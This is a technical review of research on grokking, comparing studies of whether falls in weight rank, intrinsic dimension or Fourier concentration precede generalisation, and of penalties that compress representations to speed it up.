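Truong presents the long lag as a correction to the claim by Yunis and colleagues that low rank coincides with generalisation. Much of the disagreement arises because Yunis and colleagues describe when low-rank behaviour begins, while Truong measures when the rank stops falling. The rank can start falling when generalisation jumps and take another 18,000 steps to settle.

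*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) gives independent evidence of late compression on Dyck (sequences of brackets) and SCAN (translating simple commands into actions), two tasks unrelated to modular arithmetic. The study tracks the query matrix, a weight matrix in the attention mechanism. On Dyck, its largest singular values started nearly equal, at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 of one run, the largest was 1.24 and the next was below 0.001, so the matrix had practically one direction left. The gap between them was still small when the network generalised, and most of the widening came long afterwards. Without weight decay, the gap stayed small throughout. The study concludes that continued weight decay causes the gap to widen after generalisation, so the widening cannot be a precondition for generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra likewise report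 that weight matrices compress after the onset of generalisation rather than after memorisation.

Clamping the norm is an unusual way to train, and it exaggerates the effect. When Truong let weight decay act freely on the plain network, the median rank still roughly halved, from 37 at the onset to a final value of 18 for addition, and from 35 to 18 for multiplication. On parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the rank fell from 23 to 3. The participation ratio and stable rank also fell after the onset on addition, so the result does not depend on which measure of effective rank is used.

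The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer, where the embedding's rank at the onset was typically about 1.3 times its final value and the unembedding's was up to 1.5 times. The embedding took a median of 27,000 steps to settle, but this estimate is less reliable than the one for the plain network because each setting had only three seeds, 9 of the 39 runs never reached 90% test accuracy, and runs with the same clamped norm could generalise after 1,000 steps or after more than 100,000.

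### Adding LayerNorm

To find out why the architectures differed, Truong trained a plain network and two transformers with freely acting weight decay. The two transformers were identical except that one used LayerNorm. This common component of transformers shifts and rescales each activation vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a standard size. For each network, Truong calculated how much of the total compression had already happened at the onset:

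share = (r_start − r_onset) / (r_start − r_end)

The share of compression that happened before the onset was 0.87 in the transformer without LayerNorm, 0.25 in the one with it, and 0.66 in the plain network. Adding LayerNorm to the transformer therefore moved most of the compression to after the onset.

Truong also reports that the onset value was about 1.5, 3.2 and 1.5 times the final value in the three networks, respectively. Together with the shares, these ratios give a rough idea of how the rank changed throughout training. The table assumes that each embedding starts at an effective rank of 47, the value for a random matrix of the size used in the plain network.

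| Network | Share of the fall before the onset | Rank at the start | Rank at the onset | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | 47 | about 15 | about 10 |
| Plain network | 0.66 | 47 | about 29 | about 19 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | 47 | about 38 | about 12 |

The transformer without LayerNorm is the most favourable case for using falling rank as an early warning. Its embedding lost most of its rank before test accuracy reached 90%, then took a long time to lose the rest, so it is misleading to say that compression "lags" generalisation here.

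A share of 0.87 still doesn't make the fall a useful warning, because it counts everything since the first training step. Some of the drop may have happened during memorisation, when it would be little help in predicting a jump thousands of steps later, and some while test accuracy was already climbing towards 90%. We would need the full curves to see how much of the fall took place during the plateau, when a warning would be useful.

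The experiment used few seeds and ended after 60,000 steps, so the direction of the LayerNorm effect is more reliable than its size. The cause is unknown. Truong suspected that normalisation makes the network insensitive to the scale of its embedding, which would let it answer correctly before the embedding had compressed. To test this, Truong took the transformer without LayerNorm and added only a rescaling of the embedding vectors. Truong predicted before the run that the share would drop below 0.40, but it was 0.90. Insensitivity to the embedding's scale therefore does not explain the delay.

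### Runs that never settle

Truong's analysis guards against several mistakes that are easy to make when measuring rank during training. It flags runs as too short if they end before the embedding has compressed, because their lag is unknown and counting only completed runs would make compression look faster than it is. It also separately reports settings that generalise only partly. If the setting that stayed at rank 42 had remained in the addition data, it could have given the false impression that generalisation and compression respond in opposite ways to the weight norm.

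A rank that looks final can also be temporary. In some plain networks with a low weight decay of 0.5, the embedding had a rank of about 22 at the onset and stayed there for a while. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. A run stopped on the plateau would have given a final rank of 22. This second collapse is also a problem for using rank to predict a jump in generalisation, because the network had already generalised. Truong therefore requires the rank to have levelled off before treating it as final, although no finite run can rule out a later fall.

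One of Truong's early results did not hold with more data. On addition, the time at which the embedding settled seemed to follow the weight norm closely across five clamped settings, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.29 with nine settings. On multiplication, it fell from 0.40 with four settings to 0.18 with seven.

Another apparent regularity, which Truong calls the "depth law", held on both tasks but failed elsewhere. In the clamped plain networks, a larger weight norm always went with a lower final rank (a rank correlation of −1.0). In clamped transformers, the correlation was only 0.14 for the embedding, and for the activations it was 0.82, meaning that a larger norm tended to go with a higher rank. When weight decay acted freely on the plain network, stronger decay led to a higher final rank on the modular tasks. A researcher with a new architecture therefore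 can't use the weight norm to predict the final rank or to judge whether the current rank is close to it.

### Intrinsic dimension can rise first

Some measures of complexity rise before they fall. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, trained 16 two-layer transformers on division modulo 97, varying the weight decay and the amount of training data. They measured the intrinsic dimension of the last-layer activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying within the cloud of activations.

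Their method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the probability that μ exceeds a value x is

P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

The typical ratio therefore indicates the dimension. Half of all points have a ratio above 1.41 in two dimensions, but above only 1.04 in 16 dimensions, where the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

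Intrinsic dimension and effective rank can differ widely for the same activations, and a fall in one does not imply a fall in the other. A closed curve that winds through ten directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point can only move back and forth along it, but its effective rank can be as high as 10.

Brown and colleagues saw the dimension drop suddenly when validation accuracy rose. But in runs that generalised late, such as one trained on 15% of the data with a weight decay of 0.01, it first spiked as accuracy began to improve and then fell below its earlier plateau. They suggest that the spike may mark an escape from a local minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights cannot improve. The network may also hold parts of the memorising and generalising solutions at the same time, which would take up more dimensions than either alone. Because the dimension rises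 first in these slow runs, a monitor set to detect a fall would miss the beginning of the jump where a warning would be most useful.

*Grokking as Compression* (2023) reports a different order of events, using the linear mapping number, which roughly counts how many different linear functions a network applies across its inputs. In small plain networks, this number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, so by this measure compression was under way before the jump. On one task, comparing binary strings digit by digit, the number rose briefly after the network generalised, then fell again.

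In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, the dimension fell to an average minimum of 8.53 in networks that generalised and 16.16 in those that did not generalise within 40,000 steps. These minimums were taken over each complete run, so they do not show that the dimension could have separated the two groups before the jump. The groups also differed in weight decay and training data. In the same paper, stronger weight decay lowered the dimension in image classifiers that all fitted their training data perfectly. Beyond a certain strength, increasing the weight decay further still lowered the dimension, but validation accuracy got worse.

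## Weight-matrix rank in networks that generalise and networks that only memorise

Mehendale and Chopra trained networks that only memorised their data and networks that generalised late, and tracked the rank of the weight matrices in both. In their transformer, the main fall in rank began after test accuracy had started climbing, and it was steepest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%. The rank fell much less in networks that did not generalise. They conclude that this compression is a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

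### The networks and their controls

Mehendale and Chopra trained their one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 for 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0. The model has no LayerNorm, which in Truong's experiment moved most of the embedding's compression to after the onset. Their timing results concern the matrix W_in, which carries the attention mechanism's output into the block that processes it. They developed their timing measure on 15 seeds, 14 of which generalised, then checked it on 15 new seeds, all of which generalised.

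Seven transformers served as negative controls. One was the seed that had failed to generalise, and the other six had a weaker weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3. All seven memorised their training pairs but had a final test accuracy of only 2 to 13%. Some may just have been slow to generalise, since Manir and Rupa's transformers with a weight decay of 0.1 generalised, but on average long after step 25,000.

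The plain network has one hidden layer of 128 units, which square their inputs. It trained on 35% of the pairs for 100,000 steps with a squared-error loss. Addition modulo 97, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113 each had 15 seeds. Five control networks trained on shuffled answers. They reached 90% training accuracy at about step 7,300 but finished at 84%, so they never fully memorised their data.

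### When the transformer's rank falls

The rank of W_in falls twice, and Mehendale and Chopra leave out the first fall by ignoring the first 4,000 steps. The initial weights are random and spread over all 128 directions. At this learning rate and weight decay, the optimiser multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, in addition to any change from the training loss, so only about 2% of the initial weights' size is left after 4,000 steps (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). The learned weights occupy fewer directions. As they come to make up more of the matrix, the effective rank drops to about 60% of its initial value and then levels off.

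This first fall happens whether or not the network is about to generalise. A monitor that reacts to the first large fall in rank would go off thousands of steps too early, and would probably also go off in many runs that never generalise.

Truong found that 87% of the compression in a transformer without LayerNorm came before the onset, and the early fall may also explain much of this. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, about 78% of the fall in the embedding's rank and about 68% of the fall in W_in's rank came before the onset, counting from step 0. Excluding the early fall, the share for W_in is 37%.

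The second fall closely follows the onset of generalisation. Across the 29 seeds that generalised, it was steepest an average of 905 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. The onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, and their correlation with the step of steepest fall was 0.99. Every network had memorised its pairs by step 250, so a delayed effect of memorisation should have come at about the same step in every run, but the step of steepest fall varied by more than 4,000 steps. The average lag was similar in the 15 new seeds (850 steps) and the original ones (964 steps), and none of the new seeds had its steepest fall before the onset.

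The steepest point of the fall in rank usually comes too late to predict anything, despite the correlation of 0.99. The start of the fall came 1,888 steps before the onset on average, but by then test accuracy averaged 34% and had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 seeds. The count of 28 is slightly high because it includes three seeds that passed 10% in a brief fluctuation at step 500. Even so, anyone with a test set would usually have seen accuracy rising before the rank began to fall.

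Someone without labelled test data could still benefit from 1,900 steps of notice, but they could not have identified the start of the fall, as Mehendale and Chopra define it, when it happened. The start is the point where the fall reaches 20% of its peak rate, and the peak comes about 2,800 steps later.

### Whether the size of the fall gives a warning

From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank of W_in fell by 60% on average in the networks that generalised, compared with 15 to 23% in the seven that did not. This separates the two groups clearly after training, but most of the difference appears too late to be useful. Only 37% of the fall came before the onset, so a typical generalising network had lost about 22% of its rank (0.37 × 60%) when it reached 95% test accuracy. Some of the networks that never generalised lost at least that much by the end of their runs. A rule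 that ignored falls of that size would typically trigger around the onset or later.

The speed of the fall gives slightly more information. The effective rank of a network that generalised fell by about 10.4 per 1,000 steps at its fastest, compared with 2.1 to 4.6 in the controls. The fall is defined as starting at 20% of its peak speed, which is only about 2.1, the same as the peak in the slowest controls. A threshold of 5 would have given no false alarms in these seven runs. A typical successful run would have crossed it at about half its peak speed, somewhere between 1,900 steps before the onset and 900 steps after it. Such a threshold might help to confirm without labels that a network is generalising, but this one was chosen from finished runs and would need testing on new ones.

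Mehendale and Chopra also compared seeds at the same training step by counting the singular directions that carry 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The table gives the averages for W_in at a weight decay of 1.0, with the number of seeds in brackets.

| Step | Will generalise later | Has generalised | Did not generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 73.5 (29) | – | 75 (1) |
| 10,000 | 77.2 (17) | 42.8 (12) | 84 (1) |
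| 12,500 | 72.2 (9) | 32.1 (20) | 86 (1) |
| 15,000 | 67.2 (8) | 22.4 (21) | 81 (1) |

At step 5,000, the seeds that later succeeded were practically indistinguishable from the one that failed. Later, the seeds that had not yet succeeded had a lower count than the failed seed, by roughly one to two standard deviations. This could be a weak early sign, but some of those seeds were probably already partway through their climb, and there is only one failed seed for comparison.

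The other six controls aren't a fair comparison because their weight decay is weaker. At a weight decay of 0.1, the initial weights keep about two-thirds of their size after 4,000 steps, so part of the fall in rank measured afterwards is the early decay that the cutoff was meant to exclude. This would explain why these runs lost 22 to 23% of their rank, while the failed seed at the full weight decay lost only 15%. The true gap between successful and failed runs is therefore probably wider than it looks, but measuring it would require more failed seeds at the full weight decay.

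In other architectures, too, rank differs between networks that learn a rule and networks that memorise answers. Yunis trained a plain network, an image classifier and a speech recogniser on either true or random labels. In all three, the middle layers had a higher effective rank with random labels, although the speech recogniser did not fit its random labels perfectly. These networks were not chosen to generalise late, so the comparison is little evidence of whether a drop in rank can predict a jump in generalisation. Yunis also suggests that the lowest workable rank depends on the task. Language modelling may require some memorisation of rare words, in which case a low-rank solution may not exist.

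### A plain network that generalises at nearly full rank

The plain network reached 95% test accuracy at step 12,633 on average. Until then, the effective rank of its first layer rose slightly, from 114.6 to about 116 out of a possible 128. The rank first dropped below 99% of its maximum about 6,400 steps after the onset. The fall began after the onset in all 15 seeds and in all 30 runs on the other two tasks.

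Rank was a poor early warning here. Mehendale and Chopra tested an alarm that goes off when a quantity moves more than three standard deviations from its average over an initial baseline period. For effective rank and stable rank, the alarm came before the onset in at most two of 15 seeds. The median alarm came 8,000 to 23,500 steps after the onset, depending on the measure and the settings.

The total fall was also small, about 10%, compared with 1% in the networks trained on shuffled answers. Most of it seems to come from the optimiser, AdamW, rather than from anything the network still has to learn. AdamW divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. Late in training, most of these estimates are smaller than ε, which is 10⁻⁸ here. Dividing by ε is then equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with a learning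 rate of 0.001 / 10⁻⁸ = 100,000.

With such large steps, the strongest directions of the first layer keep growing even though the gradients are tiny. The effective rank fell because of this growth, not because the weak directions disappeared. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value roughly doubled, while the weakest 63 directions hardly changed. When Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with ε raised to 10⁻⁶, the effective rank rose from 115.1 to 117.8. With the original ε, it fell to 104.8. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases.

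Weight decay usually makes the rank fall further, but here it prevented most of the fall. The effective rank fell by 14.9% after the onset without weight decay and by only 0.5% with a weight decay of 0.1, because the decay limited the growth of the strongest directions. The onset barely moved, from step 12,700 to step 13,400. This network can therefore generalise perfectly with almost no fall in its first-layer rank.

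The transformer probably compresses more because it needs fewer frequencies. About four frequencies hold 90% of the Fourier power of its embedding, and they take up two directions each, or eight in total. The plain network spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, and each frequency takes four directions because the two numbers being added have separate inputs. Its solution occupies nearly the whole layer, so it has little to discard.

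### Capping the rank from the start

Low rank could predict generalisation without causing it. If it did cause generalisation, forcing a weight matrix to have low rank from the start should make the jump happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix W with the product of two smaller matrices, A and B. If A has r columns and B has r rows, the rank of AB cannot exceed r, whatever values A and B take during training.

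Splitting a matrix in two also changes how it learns, even if r is large enough to allow full rank. The update to A depends on the current values of B and vice versa, which can speed up training. Weight decay also acts differently, since it now shrinks A and B instead of W. For any such pair,

‖A‖² + ‖B‖² ≥ 2‖AB‖\*

where the left side adds up the squares of all the entries and ‖AB‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of AB. Keeping A and B small therefore puts pressure on the singular values of W, which favours low rank. A fair test has to compare each capped network with a control that has the same split and no cap.

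In the plain network, splitting the first layer without capping its rank brought the onset forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,670. With a cap of 32, the onset came at step 4,130. The capped network seems to generalise three times as fast as the original, but it takes about two and a half times as long as the split network with no cap. With a cap of 16 or less, no network generalised within 100,000 steps.

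In the transformer, splitting a matrix slowed generalisation instead. The table shows how many of five seeds generalised at each cap and the average step at which they began to. Without a split, all five generalised, at step 10,500 on average.

| Largest possible rank | W_in: seeds | W_in: mean onset | Embedding: seeds | Embedding: mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (split control) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
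| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The finished solution uses only about 13 directions of W_in and 8 of the embedding, so most of these caps were high enough to allow it. Yet capping W_in did not help at any rank, and 15 of the 20 networks with a capped embedding failed to generalise. Some capped groups had an earlier average onset, but those averages leave out the seeds that failed, so they don't show a speed-up.

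Each setting had only five seeds, so the details are unreliable. Four seeds succeeded with the embedding's rank capped at 24 but only one with it capped at 32, which is hard to explain by rank. If these runs had the same 25,000-step limit as the main ones, some of the failed seeds may have just needed more steps, since even the uncapped control took 18,050.

Mehendale and Chopra also tried penalising the nuclear norm of the plain network's first layer. By step 11,500, the layer's effective rank was 78.5, compared with 115.9 without the penalty, but the penalty delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty three times as strong prevented learning altogether.

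The result might be different if the solution had low rank, which it does not in this network. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) studies matrix factorisation with a low-rank target matrix. In that setting, a nuclear-norm penalty can lead to late generalisation, while a penalty on the squared size of the weights alone does not. A regulariser that changes the dimensionality of the activations, rather than the weights, has also sped up generalisation on algorithmic tasks.

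The caps show that low rank is not enough to make these networks generalise sooner. They don't show whether the fall in rank that normally happens during the jump is necessary for it. Testing that would require keeping the rank high and seeing whether the network still generalises. The plain network with strong weight decay comes close to such a test and suggests that its first layer does not have to compress, but the question remains open for the transformer.

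### Counting directions by accuracy and by outputs

Effective rank describes a weight matrix without asking which of its directions the network relies on. A more direct approach is to delete the weakest singular directions and see when the network stops working. Mehendale and Chopra did this in two ways. They counted the fewest directions that preserve 99% of test accuracy, and the fewest that keep all the outputs within 10% of their original values:

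‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

Here f contains the network's outputs for all the test questions, and f_k contains its outputs when one weight matrix is reduced to its k strongest directions.

The two counts can differ because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the correct answer scores 0.1 more than the runner-up, and deleting a direction reduces this margin by 0.2. The network then gives the wrong answer, so the direction counts as necessary. If further training widens the margin to 0.5, deleting the same direction no longer changes the answer. The count of necessary directions falls, even though this direction affects the scores as much as before.

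In the plain network, the number of directions needed for accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, which looks like a clear collapse just after the onset. Over the same period, the median margin more than quadrupled. The number of directions needed for the outputs was about 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000. By the end of training, the number needed for accuracy had risen again to 89.

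The squared-error loss is a likely reason for the high output count. Its targets are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96, a pattern that contains all 97 Fourier components in equal amounts. Leaving out one frequency, which accounts for two components, changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%. That exceeds the 10% allowance, so the network can't stay within it if it drops any frequency.

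The narrowing was real in the transformer. Each of the four main matrices needed 27 to 53 directions to preserve the outputs 3,000 steps before the onset, 11 to 17 at the onset, and 9 to 14 after another 3,000 steps. Mehendale and Chopra call this "subspace crystallization". For three of the four matrices, the fall was half complete 740 to 960 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, in at least 28 of 29 seeds. For the embedding, it was half complete at about the onset.

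The output count therefore gives an earlier signal than the steepest fall in effective rank, and it requires test questions but no answers. However, it also comes late, since accuracy was already about 60% at the halfway point. Three thousand steps before the onset, W_in needed 28 directions on average in the successful seeds, but the failed seed with the same weight decay had narrowed to 26 by the end of its run. When the successful seeds were clearly below 26, at 21 directions, their average accuracy was already 58%.

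The narrowing coincides with the removal of what the network had memorised. Mehendale and Chopra measured this with two losses from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. One is computed from only the waves that the final solution uses, and the other from everything except those waves. The loss from the waves alone was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before the onset, so the network had already built much of the general solution by then. The loss without the waves was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps later, as the memorised part disappeared, and the output count fell at the same time. The loss from the waves alone changes first, but computing it requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using.

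### False alarms from Fourier concentration

A measure of how wave-like the weights are could avoid this requirement, because it needs no particular frequencies. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used one in *To grok or not to grok* to separate units that generalise from units that memorise. They trained networks on data that included some deliberately wrong answers, which a network could memorise while still answering nearly all test questions correctly. Removing the least wave-like units lowered accuracy on the wrong training answers but left test accuracy high. Removing the most wave-like units had the opposite effect.

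The measure is called the Fourier inverse participation ratio. In the version that Mehendale and Chopra use for the plain network, it is

IPR = (1/128) Σₖ Σ_f ŵₖ(f)⁴

where ŵₖ(f) is the strength of frequency f in the weights of unit k, scaled so that the squares add up to one. A unit that follows a single wave scores 1/2, because the wave appears at both f and 97 − f. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03.

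Doshi and colleagues found that this measure rises during grokking, so it might serve as an early warning. With a baseline of 5,000 steps, the alarm for the transformer's embedding went off before the onset in all 14 seeds tested, with a median lead of 5,250 steps. But it also went off in all seven transformers that did not generalise.

In the plain network, the alarm nearly always went off as soon as the baseline period ended, whatever its length. Baselines of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave median leads of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps. The lead was the time between the end of the baseline and the onset, so a researcher could have obtained almost any lead by changing the baseline's length. The alarm also went off in all five networks trained on shuffled answers.

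Mehendale and Chopra ran the same test on the concentration of the singular values of W_in, which is closer to a measure of rank. With baselines of 2,500 and 5,000 steps, the test also gave early alarms in every successful seed and false alarms in all seven controls. With a baseline of 10,000 steps, it gave early alarms in all nine seeds that had not yet generalised, with a median lead of 750 steps, and false alarms in three of the seven controls. The longest baseline makes the test more informative, but the short lead and frequent false alarms would make it difficult to act on.

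Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on the plain network, and only one gave an early alarm in every seed and no false alarms. It used the size of the gradient and had a median lead of 2,500 steps. With a shorter baseline, the same measure gave false alarms in all five controls. They treat the result as exploratory because one success in 63 attempts could easily be luck.

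Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, reached a similar result with a different Fourier-type signal, which measures how many hidden units share the same dominant wave, or its equivalent in non-cyclic tasks. Sivasankar trained 180 two-layer transformers on nine tasks, and 179 generalised. Memorisation came before the onset of generalisation in all 179, and on every task its average lead was longer than the signal's. A long lead is therefore weak evidence that a signal is useful, since noting when training accuracy reaches 99% gives a longer one.

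The timing of the signal was also a poor predictor of the timing of the jump, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 within tasks. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the signal and the onset of the jump varied more between seeds than the onset itself. On multiplication modulo 97, for example, the standard deviation was 1,110 steps for the gap and 549 for the onset. Always guessing the average onset would have produced smaller errors than waiting for the signal and adding the average gap.

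Sivasankar has withdrawn the causal and predictive claims in the first version of the paper, which dealt with modular addition. On that task, a Fourier measure led the jump in generalisation by about 1,700 steps on average, but given the withdrawal, this lead should not count as evidence that the measure can predict the jump.

### Tasks beyond cyclic groups

All of Mehendale and Chopra's tasks involve cyclic groups, where answers wrap around a circle. They suggest testing the timing on a task where the order of the inputs matters. They also trained their two architectures with different loss functions, weight decay and training lengths, but separate experiments on the plain network suggest that neither loss nor weight decay explains why only the transformer narrows during the jump.

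Sivasankar's experiments include such a task, combining permutations of five objects. The Fourier-type signal came before the onset in all 20 runs, and in ten of them it came before the network had memorised its training pairs at step 900. Sivasankar also averaged the hidden activations over questions with the same answer and measured the participation ratio of their singular values, which fell from 9.3 when the signal appeared to at most 1.7 at the end of training. The activations therefore narrowed considerably on this task too, but the two measurements are too far apart to show whether most of the narrowing came before or after the network generalised.

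## Forcing representations into fewer dimensions

Truong and colleagues tried to keep representations from collapsing and delayed the jump in generalisation by about 5,000 steps. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) tried the reverse, adding a penalty that pushes activations into fewer dimensions early in training. Networks with the penalty generalised at about step 7,000 instead of step 362,000. Kazanskii also found that, without the penalty, activations fall into fewer dimensions so early that the drop does little to predict when the jump will come.

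### A penalty on the weaker directions

At each hidden layer, Kazanskii computes the eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … of the representation covariance and adds up all those beyond a target number d\*:

L = Σ_{j > d\*} μⱼ

With a target of 16 in a layer of width 128, L is the variance along the 112 weakest directions, and variance along the strongest 16 costs nothing. The sum of L over all hidden layers, multiplied by a strength λ, is added to the training loss. The strength starts at zero and then follows a smooth ramp:

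λ(t) = λ_max (1 − cos πq) / 2

Here q rises from 0 to 1 during the ramp. In the main experiments, the network trains normally for 2,000 steps, then λ rises to 1 over the next 333.

The plain network has a first hidden layer and three further blocks, each ending in LayerNorm. Kazanskii trained it with a weight decay of 0.1 on 30% of the questions in three tasks: addition modulo 97, division modulo 97 and combining permutations of five objects. A small two-layer transformer learned addition and division, and a larger three-layer one learned the permutations.

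Generalisation counts as reached only when training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is above 99.9% in ten consecutive checks, ten steps apart. On addition, this allows at most six mistakes per check in 6,587 test questions. This strict criterion puts the onset of generalisation later than a 95% or 99% threshold would, which makes every lead somewhat longer.

### Halving at step 19,000, generalisation at step 283,000

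Kazanskii dates the collapse to the first step at which the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer falls below half its initial value. Without the penalty, four of the five networks trained on addition generalised. In all four, the collapse came before the onset of generalisation, by an average of 264,300 steps. The collapse came at step 19,100 on average, and the onset at step 283,400.

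When the participation ratio halves, the run is only 7% complete, and the remaining wait is about 14 times the wait so far. Anyone who took the halving as a sign that the jump was close would probably give up long before it came. Stopping training soon after the halving would leave a network that had not generalised.

A very long lead could still be useful if it were consistent across runs, but this one had a standard deviation of 33,800 steps, about the same as that of the onset (33,500). Together with the standard deviation of the halving step (2,000), these figures imply a correlation of about −0.1 between the halving and the onset. An estimate from four runs is very rough, but there is no sign that networks which narrowed earlier also generalised earlier. Using the halving step to predict the onset would have worked no better than guessing the average onset for every run.

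We also don't know how often the participation ratio halves in networks that never generalise. The fifth network had not generalised by step 500,000, and Kazanskii left it out of the lag analysis. Ten narrower networks and five without weight decay, reported elsewhere in the paper, also failed to generalise within the budget and could serve as negative controls. Their halving times would help answer the question, but the lag analysis covers only addition in the plain network of width 128. Kazanskii's statement that collapse precedes generalisation across all tasks and architectures is much broader than that analysis.

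Kazanskii also describes the dimension as staying high for most of training and then collapsing sharply near the jump. That collapse can't be the same event as a halving 7% of the way through. Most likely, the dimension falls twice, as the rank of W_in did in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, first to below half its initial value early in training, then sharply near the jump. The measured lead is for the early fall. Kazanskii gives no lead for the late one, which would be the more useful warning if it came before the jump. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites Kazanskii for a sharp drop "prior to or around the onset", which doesn't distinguish the two falls.

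### How much the penalty speeds up generalisation

With a target of 16, the plain network learned addition in 6,900 steps on average, compared with 362,100 without the penalty. Kazanskii calls this a 52-fold speed-up, but the baseline average counts the failed run as 500,000 steps. Using the 283,400 steps of the successful runs in the lag analysis instead still gives a speed-up of about 41-fold. With the best schedule for each task, the average fell from 330,900 to 8,400 steps on division and from 300,200 to 12,800 on permutations.

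Kazanskii then fixed one schedule per task and varied the target over ten seeds. The table gives the average onset in thousands of steps, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Failed runs count as 500.

| Target d\* | Addition | Division | Permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (5 seeds) | 362.1 (4) | 330.9 (5) | 300.2 (3) |
| 2 | 17.0 (10) | 81.1 (9) | 209.3 (7) |
| 4 | 17.6 (10) | 62.3 (9) | 183.8 (7) |
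| 8 | 15.2 (10) | 64.8 (10) | 176.6 (9) |
| 16 | 7.0 (10) | 37.1 (10) | 176.5 (9) |
| 32 | 8.0 (10) | 19.5 (10) | 217.2 (7) |
| 48 | 14.5 (10) | 61.9 (9) | 176.5 (8) |
| 64 | 7.0 (10) | 60.9 (9) | 181.3 (9) |

Kazanskii concludes that targets of 8 or below make generalisation on addition slower and less regular. The average step counts are about twice as high as at a target of 16, but a few very slow runs may explain most of this. The standard deviation at a target of 8 is 24,300 steps, which fits nine runs at about 7,000 steps and one above 80,000. In the lag analysis, five seeds with the same target averaged 6,700 steps. The target of 48 has a similarly high average and spread, although it compresses much less.

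Very weak penalties had little effect, and very strong ones made training unstable or prevented generalisation. The best λ_max was 1 for addition, 3.33 for division and 33.3 for permutations, so someone with a new task would have to search for a good value.

Kazanskii also varied the starting step. On addition, the average onset followed a U-shape:

| Penalty starts at step | Average onset |
|---|---|
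| 500 | 21,900 |
| 1,000 | 12,700 |
| 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 4,000 | 8,100 |
| 8,000 | 21,400 |
| 16,000 | 25,500 |

Kazanskii suggests that an early penalty disrupts useful representations and a late one acts on a network that has become rigid. But part of the rise on the right is unavoidable, since a penalty that starts at step 16,000 can't bring the jump forward to step 7,000. The other tasks don't show this pattern. On division, starting at step 500 or 1,000 gave averages of about 15,000 and 13,000, while starting between 2,000 and 8,000 gave more than 60,000, with one failure in ten at each setting. On permutations, the runs vary too much to show a trend.

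Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, found that another penalty, which pulls together the representations of questions with the same answer, worked best early in training. Applying it only for the first 2,000 epochs gave a median speed-up of 2.7, compared with 1.25 when it stayed on throughout. The best time to intervene may depend on the intervention.

### Stronger weight decay does nearly as well

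The baseline network is slow partly because its weight decay is only 0.1. When Kazanskii raised it to 1.0 and used no penalty, all five networks generalised, after an average of 27,200 steps with a standard deviation of 43,900. That average and spread are only possible if one network took more than 100,000 steps and the other four averaged fewer than 9,000. A typical run with strong weight decay was therefore about as fast as one with the penalty. The penalty still looks more reliable, since none of its ten runs at a target of 16 was nearly as slow as the slowest run without it. But strong weight decay alone seems to give most of the 52-fold speed-up.

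Kazanskii also tried GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. All five runs generalised, but they took 372,100 steps on average, no faster than the baseline. With GrokFast and the penalty together, none of five networks generalised.

The penalty takes little compute. Estimating the covariance from a random 5% of the training examples (141) at each step gave an average onset of 7,900 steps, compared with 35,800 for 28 examples. This suggests that a small sample is also enough to estimate the spectrum for monitoring.

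### Weaker results in transformers

In the transformer, the best settings moved the average onset from 66,400 to 33,000 steps on addition, from 89,400 to 48,700 on division and from 72,600 to 48,900 on permutations. Kazanskii chose these settings from several sweeps with five seeds each, and picking the best of many noisy averages exaggerates the benefit.

Some sweeps repeat a setting with the same seeds, so we can estimate the noise. On addition, the best setting took 34,500, 33,000 and 34,100 steps, so the speed-up is probably real. On permutations, the best setting took 68,000, 48,900 and 93,600 steps. The paper's headline figure is the lowest of these, and their average of about 70,200 is hardly better than the baseline. On division, the same setting took 49,100 steps in one sweep and 101,100 in another.

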